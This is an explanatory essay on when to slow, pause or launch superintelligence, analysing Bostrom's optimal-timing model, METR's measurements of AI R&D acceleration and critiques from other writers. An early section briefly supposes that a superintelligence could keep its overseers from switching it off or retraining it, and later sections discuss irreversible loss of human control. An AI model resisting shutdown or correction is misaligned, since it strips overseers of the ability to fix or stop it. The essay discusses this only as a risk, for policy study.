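# When to intervene before superintelligence: early action, later options and what counts as success

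## What does it mean to intervene before superintelligence, and what is being timed?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive work. No such system exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, and writers in philosophy, economics and AI policy debate whether anyone should slow, stop or redirect them, and when. The best-known writer on the timing question is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. People who agree with him that superintelligence is possible and dangerous still disagree widely about when to act. Some want a halt now, while others would keep developing AI quickly and stop briefly near the end.

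Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and economic growth that speeds up by several orders of magnitude. They assume such machines will arrive this century and work out what policy would follow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence and means AI at roughly human level across all domains. The transition is the period in which the most capable AI passes from below human level to superintelligence and people put it to use. The boundary between AGI and superintelligence is unclear, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, declines to define either term precisely because his argument does not depend on that boundary.

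Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system on examples and rewards instead of writing its goals line by line. They then have to infer what it has learned from its behaviour, and good behaviour in testing is compatible with more than one set of goals. Launch is the moment when a superintelligent system is fully deployed. Bostrom concedes that there may be no such moment, only a long run of incremental advances and releases, but he assumes one for simplicity because a single date makes the trade-offs easier to see.

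Many writers expect the transition to superintelligence to be hard to reverse. Early versions of a superintelligence might quickly build better ones, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and this could leave little time to notice a mistake. A system that plans better than its overseers could also keep them from switching it off or retraining it, if its goals gave it a reason to. Even a well-behaved system would be hard to withdraw, because copies, published methods, and an economy that had come to depend on it would remain. A failure that killed everyone would leave nobody to try again. All of this is uncertain, and if the change comes through many small deployments, people would get some chances to learn from failures, which weakens the case for settling everything beforehand.

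### Four moments for action

Preparing now means building the ability to act later without changing the pace of development. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, for example, that international bodies spend time on hypothetical coordination problems and that governments work harder on the real ones they already face, so that somebody has practice before a larger problem arrives.

Restraint before AGI means slowing or stopping development while the dangerous systems do not yet exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose would have no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a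 very long delay. Milder forms of restraint are called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI without necessarily stopping it.

A pause is a temporary halt to improving the most capable systems, and it can also come late, once AGI exists but before full deployment. Bostrom favours a late pause in many of the cases he models. Under his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developers move quickly to AGI, then pause briefly to make the finished system safer.

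Correction afterwards happens once superintelligence is already in use. For instance, a group of states might set up a monitoring regime to detect and intercept any attempt to use the technology destructively, which Bostrom and colleagues discuss as a way of stabilising the world. They also warn that if superintelligence led to the invention of a cheap device capable of destroying humanity, containing it could require extreme and novel forms of surveillance and global agreement.

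People can intervene at more than one of these moments, and a late pause may be impossible without earlier preparation. Those who act in the first years have to guess what the dangerous systems will be like. After launch, people can observe the systems but may no longer be able to do much about what they see.

### State risk and step risk

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk by how they relate to time. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from making a change, and the speed of the change does not by itself affect the risk much.

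Suppose a pedestrian is standing on a narrow traffic island in the middle of a busy road. Every minute there carries a small chance that a car will mount the kerb, which is a state risk. Crossing the remaining lanes carries a step risk, which depends on whether there is a gap in the traffic and hardly at all on how long the pedestrian has been standing there. Waiting helps if the pedestrian watches for a gap, but waiting while looking at a phone adds to the state risk without reducing the step risk.

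Until superintelligence is launched, humanity faces state risk, which accumulates over time. Each year brings some chance of nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an asteroid strike, as well as any danger from the AI models already in use. The launch itself carries step risk. Delaying it automatically adds to the accumulated state risk, but reduces the step risk only if somebody uses the extra time to make the launch safer.

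Suppose the background danger is 0.5% a year and a launch today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. Launching today then gives an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Waiting a year without any progress on safety lowers that chance to 79.6% (0.995 × 0.80). Waiting therefore improves the odds only if it brings the launch risk below about 19.6%, a reduction of 0.4 of a percentage point. The required reduction is small, but it grows with the background danger. It is much larger for anyone who counts ordinary deaths as part of that danger, since Bostrom puts those at about 170,000 a day.

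Unused time can even make the step more dangerous. Computing power may keep accumulating during a halt, and this overhang could allow a sudden jump when the halt ends. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his reasoning that if more hardware exists when machine intelligence arrives, the intelligence explosion will probably be faster and people will have less opportunity to respond.

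The same guide reports that Kenzi Amodei doubted Bostrom's view that the state risk of the present is low compared with the step risk of AI. Amodei's reason was the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect something like 10²² stars and have seen no civilisation spreading among them, so at least one stage between a barren star and a spacefaring society must be extremely hard to pass. If that stage lies in humanity's future, something usually destroys societies like ours. A runaway AI is unlikely to be the cause, because it would itself spread visibly through space. The danger would then have to come from something else, quite possibly before superintelligence, and waiting would be more dangerous than Bostrom supposed. The argument is suggestive at best. The hard stage may well be behind us, at the origin of life for example, and as one reader replied, an AI could destroy its makers without colonising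 anything.

### Whose interests count, and Bostrom's changing question

How bad a delay is also depends on whose lives count. If we judge outcomes by the interests of people who exist now, which is called the person-affecting view, delay is very bad because many of the people whose lives a superintelligence might extend will die while they wait for it. The impersonal view counts all the lives that may ever exist, so an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, matters far more than a delay of years or even centuries.

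Bostrom has written from both standpoints. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that every year of delay in settling space forfeits an enormous number of possible lives, but that even a very long delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of never getting there. "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) condensed this into maxipok, the rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Superintelligence* (2014) applied this concern to AI and argued for solving the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he considered inventions that would devastate civilisation by default, and asked whether preventing this might require far stronger policing and global governance than exist today. "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026) takes the person-affecting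 view instead, and in its model, the best delay is mostly no more than a few years.

Bostrom presents the last of these as addressing a different question, rather than as a change of mind. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

For most of that period, superintelligence seemed far off. Two measurements published in November 2026 suggest that the time left for preparation and early restraint may be short. Both come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI.

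A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is estimated. METR pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against task length. The time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work unattended. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of an employee who knows the project.

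In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially. The chart before that update showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The growth rate seems fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as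 large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work were following the same trend with a delay, a factor of 33 would mean a lag of about five doublings, or about twenty months at four months per doubling. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the lag longer.

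METR's other measurement bears more directly on the intelligence explosion. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the former pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training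 compute does not explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analytical choices. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence to which METR gave the greatest weight, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. And AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Bot Mutiny adds that researchers inside the company saw "signs of life". However, the result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up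 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold called "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks it already has. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The weak results on tasks that need judgment are a reason to doubt that extrapolation. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. They also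 found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

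## How long is it worth waiting for AI to become safer?

If AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace, somebody may soon have to choose between launching a superintelligent system and holding it back while researchers make it safer. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", Bostrom calculates how long to wait. He takes the person-affecting view, so he looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most years of life on average.

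Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease might live several more months without a bypass, with a risk of death that grows by the day. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many years of better health. The patient could also wait in the hope of finding a more skilful surgeon, but might die in the meantime. Bostrom thinks all of humanity is in roughly this position, since ageing and disease will kill nearly everyone now alive within decades. He prefers this comparison to the one other writers have made with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no benefit.

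### Launch now or never

In the simplest case, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that without it the average person would live another 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

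If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life. That is more than the 40 years they could expect without superintelligence as long as x is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how much people would gain. It would drop to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, or to 67% if it also made life twice as good.

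Replying to readers of the forum version, Bostrom wrote that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", because the calculation shows only that life expectancy goes up. At a risk of 96%, people could expect 56 more years on average, even though in 24 cases out of 25 they would all die at once.

One of those readers developed the objection from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the same arithmetic favours killing a random 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the two cases may differ morally even when the averages match. For instance, the killing would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, and somebody would have to carry it out. He also agreed that the simple model ignores how benefits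 and harms fall on different people. The objection doesn't show an error in the arithmetic, but it is a good reason not to judge a launch by average lifespan alone.

### Finding the best launch date

Waiting becomes a serious option once safety research can lower the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and at m₁ = 1/1400 a year after a successful one. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year. If g is 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. As a continuous curve, the risk at time t is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). The expected years of life from a launch at time t are then:

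E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, compare what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer when the current risk is p. They gain r × p × 1,400 years per year of waiting because the launch becomes safer, plus the year itself. They lose m₀ × (1 − p) × 1,400 years, because some of them die who would otherwise have had a good chance of a very long life. With a risk of 50% falling by 10% a year, the gain is about 75 years and the loss 17.5, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, less danger remains to remove and a launch becomes more valuable, so the gain shrinks and the loss grows. They are equal when the risk reaches (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).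 The best waiting time is however long the risk takes to fall to that level:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best wait is zero.

The risk at which to launch does not depend on the initial risk, p₀, because the choice at any moment depends on the current risk and how quickly it is falling. With safety progress of 10% a year, people who start at 50% risk and people who start at 95% should both launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, although the second group gets there six years later.

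| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

These figures come from the formula and match Bostrom's table, except that the table gives 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.4, a misprint that a commenter spotted.

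Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting a decade lowers a 50% risk only to about 45%, while 22% of the people in the model die. If it falls by 90% a year, a 50% risk drops to 1% within 1.7 years, and waiting longer removes hardly any more danger. For the same starting risk, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7.6% a year. Below about 2.3% a year, it is best to launch immediately.

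About a fifth of the people alive at the start of the 9.4-year wait die before the launch. Even so, waiting raises the average person's expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910, and their chance of living to see a successful launch from 50% to 64%.

A forum commenter worried that a society following the formula would never launch, because it could decide to wait three years, repeat the calculation a year later and get three years again. That would happen only if the year had brought no safety progress. If the risk falls as expected, a 9.4-year wait becomes an 8.4-year wait after one year.

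### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a benefit the further off it is, even after allowing for the chance that they will die first. Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate, which usually lengthens the wait. At 3% a year, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years. If risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

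This happens because discounting reduces the value of a very long life far more than that of an ordinary one. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about 33 years, while an ordinary 40 years counts for 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as life without superintelligence, rather than 35 times as much. If waiting brings no safety progress, the highest risk worth taking drops from 97% to 44%.

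Some of the resulting dates make little sense in a theory about people alive today. With a 50% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best launch date is 142 years away. In the model, fewer than 3% of those people would still be alive by then, so for them this is much the same as never launching.

Better lives after the launch shorten the wait, because delay then postpones a better life as well as exposing people to death. If life becomes twice as good, the 11.3-year wait falls to 6.7 years, and if it becomes ten times as good, to 4.1. But the effect levels off, and even an infinitely better life would leave a wait of about 3.6 years. Once nearly all the value lies after the launch, further improving life after it increases the loss from a failed launch and the loss from dying beforehand in the same proportion.

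A better quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life becomes twice as good and risk falls from 50% by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But when risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, the same change lengthens the wait from 22 years to 31.

All of this treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. Most people probably don't value life that way, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom therefore adds risk aversion by making each extra year count for less than the one before. The value of a life becomes proportional to x^0.74, where x is the person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years. The exponent comes from studies of how people trade off length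 of life, with estimates typically between 0.65 and 0.85. With life twice as good and a 3% discount rate, this change lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, and cases on the borderline of immediate launch move to a short delay.

That is fairly mild caution. Someone with this utility function would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and double their remaining discounted life, but would accept one that offered 2.6 times as much. Many people would surely refuse that too. Studies of ordinary health choices may also be a poor guide to a gamble with everyone's life. For both reasons, Bostrom's finding that even substantial risk aversion changes little should carry limited weight outside the range he tested.

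### Old and young, rich and poor

An average launch date hides large differences between the dates people would choose. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, without discounting or the other adjustments. By the waiting formula, someone who can expect 10 more years of life should want a launch in about four months, while someone who can expect 60 should prefer to wait almost 13 years. They can agree on every fact about AI and still want different policies. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

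Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch than the neutral calculation, because the sick, the old and the poor are worse off and stand to gain most from speed. People in poor countries have less time to wait on average, because their remaining life expectancy is lower than in rich countries even though their populations are younger. Bostrom does not calculate the size of this effect.

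Whether the best launch date moves earlier or later depends on what makes someone badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, because an early launch could kill them before they reach seventy, and the best date would be considerably later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people value more life, though it is little help in judging how they would value another thousand years.

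Concern for relatives may not much change how long it is worth waiting. An old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but the grandchild may want an earlier one for the grandparent's. Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out among people now alive. Concern for people not yet born would not cancel out, and he leaves it out of his analysis.

### How far to trust the inputs

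Several commenters criticized the 1,400-year figure, and Bostrom replied that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". One argued that a figure of a million or a billion years would make immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases. A figure that large would push the go/no-go threshold towards 100%, but it would barely change the waiting time. Even with an unlimited lifespan after launch, the wait shortens only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Lowering the figure has a larger effect. The wait would be about 11 years if people could expect to live 200 years after a successful launch, and nearly 20 if they could expect only 60.

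Who gets the treatment matters more. In the model everyone does, but another commenter doubted this would happen, given unequal wealth and rivalry between countries. If one person in ten received it and the rest lived as before, average remaining life would be 176 years and the go/no-go threshold would fall to 77%. The other nine would face any risk of extinction for no benefit, unless superintelligence helped them in some other way.

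The death rate before the launch is a more serious problem, at least for the timing. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year from the start. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or only 0.76% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. The model uses a constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years, but real death rates are low in youth and climb steeply in old age, so the constant rate starts too high. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

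Putting 0.76% into the formula lengthens the 3.9-year wait to about 5.7 years and the 9.4-year wait to about 20. The 8-month wait, for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, becomes about 11 years. These new figures are too long, because people alive today would age during the delay and their death rate would rise, so the right answer in each case lies between the old figure and the new one. The results still suggest that Bostrom's model is biased towards haste, especially where the initial risk is moderate and safety progress is slow.

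Bostrom thinks that if background death rates change suddenly around the time AGI arrives, they are more likely to rise than fall, since near-AGI systems could spread bioweapons or raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war. Doubling the model's death rate to 5% a year would shorten the 9.4-year wait to about 4.3 years.

### Nobody knows the risk or how fast it is falling

The formula needs a starting risk, and informed people disagree widely about it. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, many people put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Under the formula, it would be best to launch immediately if that risk fell by 10% a year, and to wait about 1.6 years if it fell by 50% a year. The treaty's proponents think even a 10% risk would call for a strong response from governments.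 Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain with anything like current methods. If the risk started at 99% and fell by 1% a year, the best wait would be more than 35 years.

The rate of safety progress is just as uncertain. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. AI companies can count the papers they publish and the tests their models pass, but they can't convert these counts into a yearly percentage reduction in risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, thinks current models help safety researchers achieve much more than they did a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but says it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

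Gan also drops the assumption that safety improves just because time passes. In his model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable AI, and safety research. Safety knowledge grows faster when safety research gets a larger share. If the company stops improving its models but gives all its computing power to customers, the delay does not make a later launch safer.

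Gan's numerical example shows how much depends on this. It is based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, which need not kill everyone. If all computing power goes to safety research, halving the danger takes 2.9 months. In Bostrom's terms, that is very roughly a fall of 94% a year, so from a 50% risk the best wait would be about 1.4 years. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, the danger would fall by about 51% a year and the best wait would be about 3.8 years. In Gan's example, a company developing AI at full speed gives safety research 5% of its computing power.

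Uncertainty about how fast the risk will fall can make the best wait longer than the average of the waits for each possible rate. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and is equally likely to fall by 1% or by 50% a year. If people knew progress was slow, they should launch at once, and if they knew it was fast, they should wait 3.9 years. If they have to fix a date without knowing, the best wait is about 3.5 years, because waiting a few years does relatively little harm if progress is slow, whereas launching at once would forgo a large safety gain if it is fast. In practice people would also learn something during the delay, and Bostrom's later models allow for safety tests and for a rate of progress that changes once AGI exists.

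### Living longer without superintelligence

In the model, delay does harm mainly because people die before they can benefit. If ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, could slow ageing, delay would do less harm. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people alive now could expect to live that long. In the formula, cutting the death rate before launch to a tenth of its assumed value lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 32 years.

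A commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is before AGI arrives. Bostrom tests many rates of safety progress in detail, but his main tables hold the death rate constant until AGI. He models a sudden fall in mortality separately but gives it no probability. Whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about medicine, the objection seems right in one respect, because without that probability nobody can say how much the possibility of a breakthrough should lengthen the average wait.

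In his replies, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He noted that progress has been slow, though he hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. He gave no numbers. Other commenters raised cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, many deaths during a delay would not have to be final. Bostrom thinks there is at least a "somewhat decent chance" that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

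The model also has only two outcomes, a long healthy life or immediate death. One commenter feared a third, in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Counting outcomes worse than death would make an early launch less attractive. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would make a failed launch less bad than he assumes.

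### What people want, and who decides

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were already ill. But he is right that the calculation shows only whether the gamble would lengthen people's lives on average, not whether they would choose it.

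Haggstrom also says that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a company's launch of superintelligence. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. When a forum commenter made a similar complaint, Bostrom answered that people can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, much as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient who then decides. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who would have the right to act on it.

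Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody can simply set a launch date, and attempts to influence it may have side effects worse than the delay or haste they were meant to prevent. Haggstrom is unconvinced, and calls the passage that limits the analysis to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions readers will still draw from the paper. Bostrom does state some claims without conditions, including the surgery analogy. But using the formula to guide policy requires choosing a starting risk and a rate of safety progress, and ordinary choices of both give anything from an immediate launch to a wait of more than a decade.

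## Does the answer change if future generations count?

Bostrom's waiting formula counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. That loss could be vastly larger, so people who hold the impersonal view should usually wait longer for a safer launch. How much longer depends mainly on how likely humanity is to destroy itself some other way in the meantime.

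### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that stars emit energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could support people with it, so a great many possible lives are lost for every year that passes before humanity settles other star systems. He estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷, then about 10³⁸ possible lives are lost for each century of delay, or 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a person can be simulated, he gives a lower estimate based on 10 billion biological humans per star, which still amounts to more than 10¹³ possible lives lost every second.

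Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than haste, which is the basis for maxipok. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the resources remain usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes only 1% of them. Bostrom therefore writes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

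The argument works for any view, utilitarian or not, on which the value of good lives adds up and does not depend on when people live them. Bostrom thinks it still holds if we discount the future somewhat.

The same paper sketches the person-affecting answer. If nobody alive in 2003 could live to benefit from settling space, extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of six billion people. Bostrom called preventing this very important but "not completely dominating". However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within the lifetimes of people then alive below 1%. Someone who cares only about existing people should then put more emphasis on speed, and weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" works this out in detail 23 years later, which supports Bostrom's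 claim that he is answering a different question and has not changed his mind.

### The danger of waiting

"Astronomical Waste" compares risk only with lost time, and leaves out the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay. So even if one percentage point of risk is worth ten million years, it doesn't follow that humanity should wait for centuries. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom lists among earlier work on timing, ignores lost time and counts only the danger.

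Let n be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence, and let p(t) be the chance that a launch at time t causes one. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends the other dangers for good. Humanity's chance of a long future is then:

S(t) = e^(−nt) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. To find the best date, set the derivative to zero:

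S′(t) = e^(−nt) × [−p′(t) − n(1 − p(t))] = 0, so −p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) = n

The left-hand side of the last equation is the percentage by which another year of waiting improves the chance of a safe launch. Humanity should wait while this percentage is above n and launch when it falls to n. If launch risk declines at a steady rate r, as in Bostrom's model, that happens when the risk reaches n/(n + r).

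This is Bostrom's threshold with n in place of the death rate before launch and zero in place of the rate afterwards. The two views use the same arithmetic, but one considers the risk that individuals die during the delay and the other the risk that humanity dies out. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year, whereas humanity's chance of dying out in any given year is much lower.

Suppose launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's formula then gives a wait of about 0.7 years. The impersonal wait depends on n, and nobody knows its true value, so the two values used here are only illustrative. If n is 0.1%, the impersonal wait is about 29 years, by which time launch risk has fallen to 0.9%. If n is 1%, the wait is about 8 years, and launch risk is still 8.7% at the end of it.

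| Yearly fall in launch risk | Person-affecting wait | Impersonal wait, n = 1% | Impersonal wait, n = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 79 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 7.9 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |

Every row starts from a launch risk of 20%. When safety improves very quickly, the two views nearly agree, because a short wait removes most of the danger. They differ most when progress is slow and the rest of the world is fairly safe.

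With 10% progress and n at 0.1%, waiting 29 years instead of 0.7 raises humanity's chance of a long future from 81% to 96%. But just over half of the people in Bostrom's model would die before the launch, and their average remaining life would drop from about 1,120 years to about 690. If n were really 1%, the same wait would give humanity only a 74% chance, worse than the 80% from launching immediately. A wrong guess about background danger can therefore do as much harm as the wrong moral view. An eight-year wait looks like a decent hedge. It gives humanity a 91% chance if n is 0.1% and 84% if n is 1%, and it shortens the average remaining life by only about 6%.

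The gap between the two views is also partly due to the inflated death rate in Bostrom's model. With a realistic rate, the person-affecting wait in this example would be between 0.7 and 11 years, so it may not be far from the impersonal wait if n is as high as 1%.

If natural disasters were the only danger during the wait, a much longer wait would be justified. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. With a risk that low, the best wait in this example would be at least 93 years. So the case for a shorter wait depends almost entirely on dangers that people create, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

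The impersonal view doesn't support a permanent ban in this model. Even if waiting eventually made the launch perfectly safe, a wait of more than 223 years at n = 0.1% would leave humanity with less than the 80% chance of survival it had at the start. At n = 1%, the limit is 22 years. These limits depend on superintelligence removing the other dangers. If it left them unchanged, survival alone would give no reason to launch.

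Binder also points out that a government might care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A government facing a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch a superintelligence at a risk of 8.7%, although humanity might do better to wait until the risk fell to 0.9%. Binder concludes that sharing a safety technique could increase total danger by tempting such a government to launch. This seems right only if the government would otherwise have waited until somebody could launch more safely. If it was going to launch at 8.7% anyway, a technique that lowers the risk to 5% helps everyone.

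### How much risk is prosperity worth?

Binder's model treats all good futures as equally valuable. Economists have asked how much danger people should accept for a richer future. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use.

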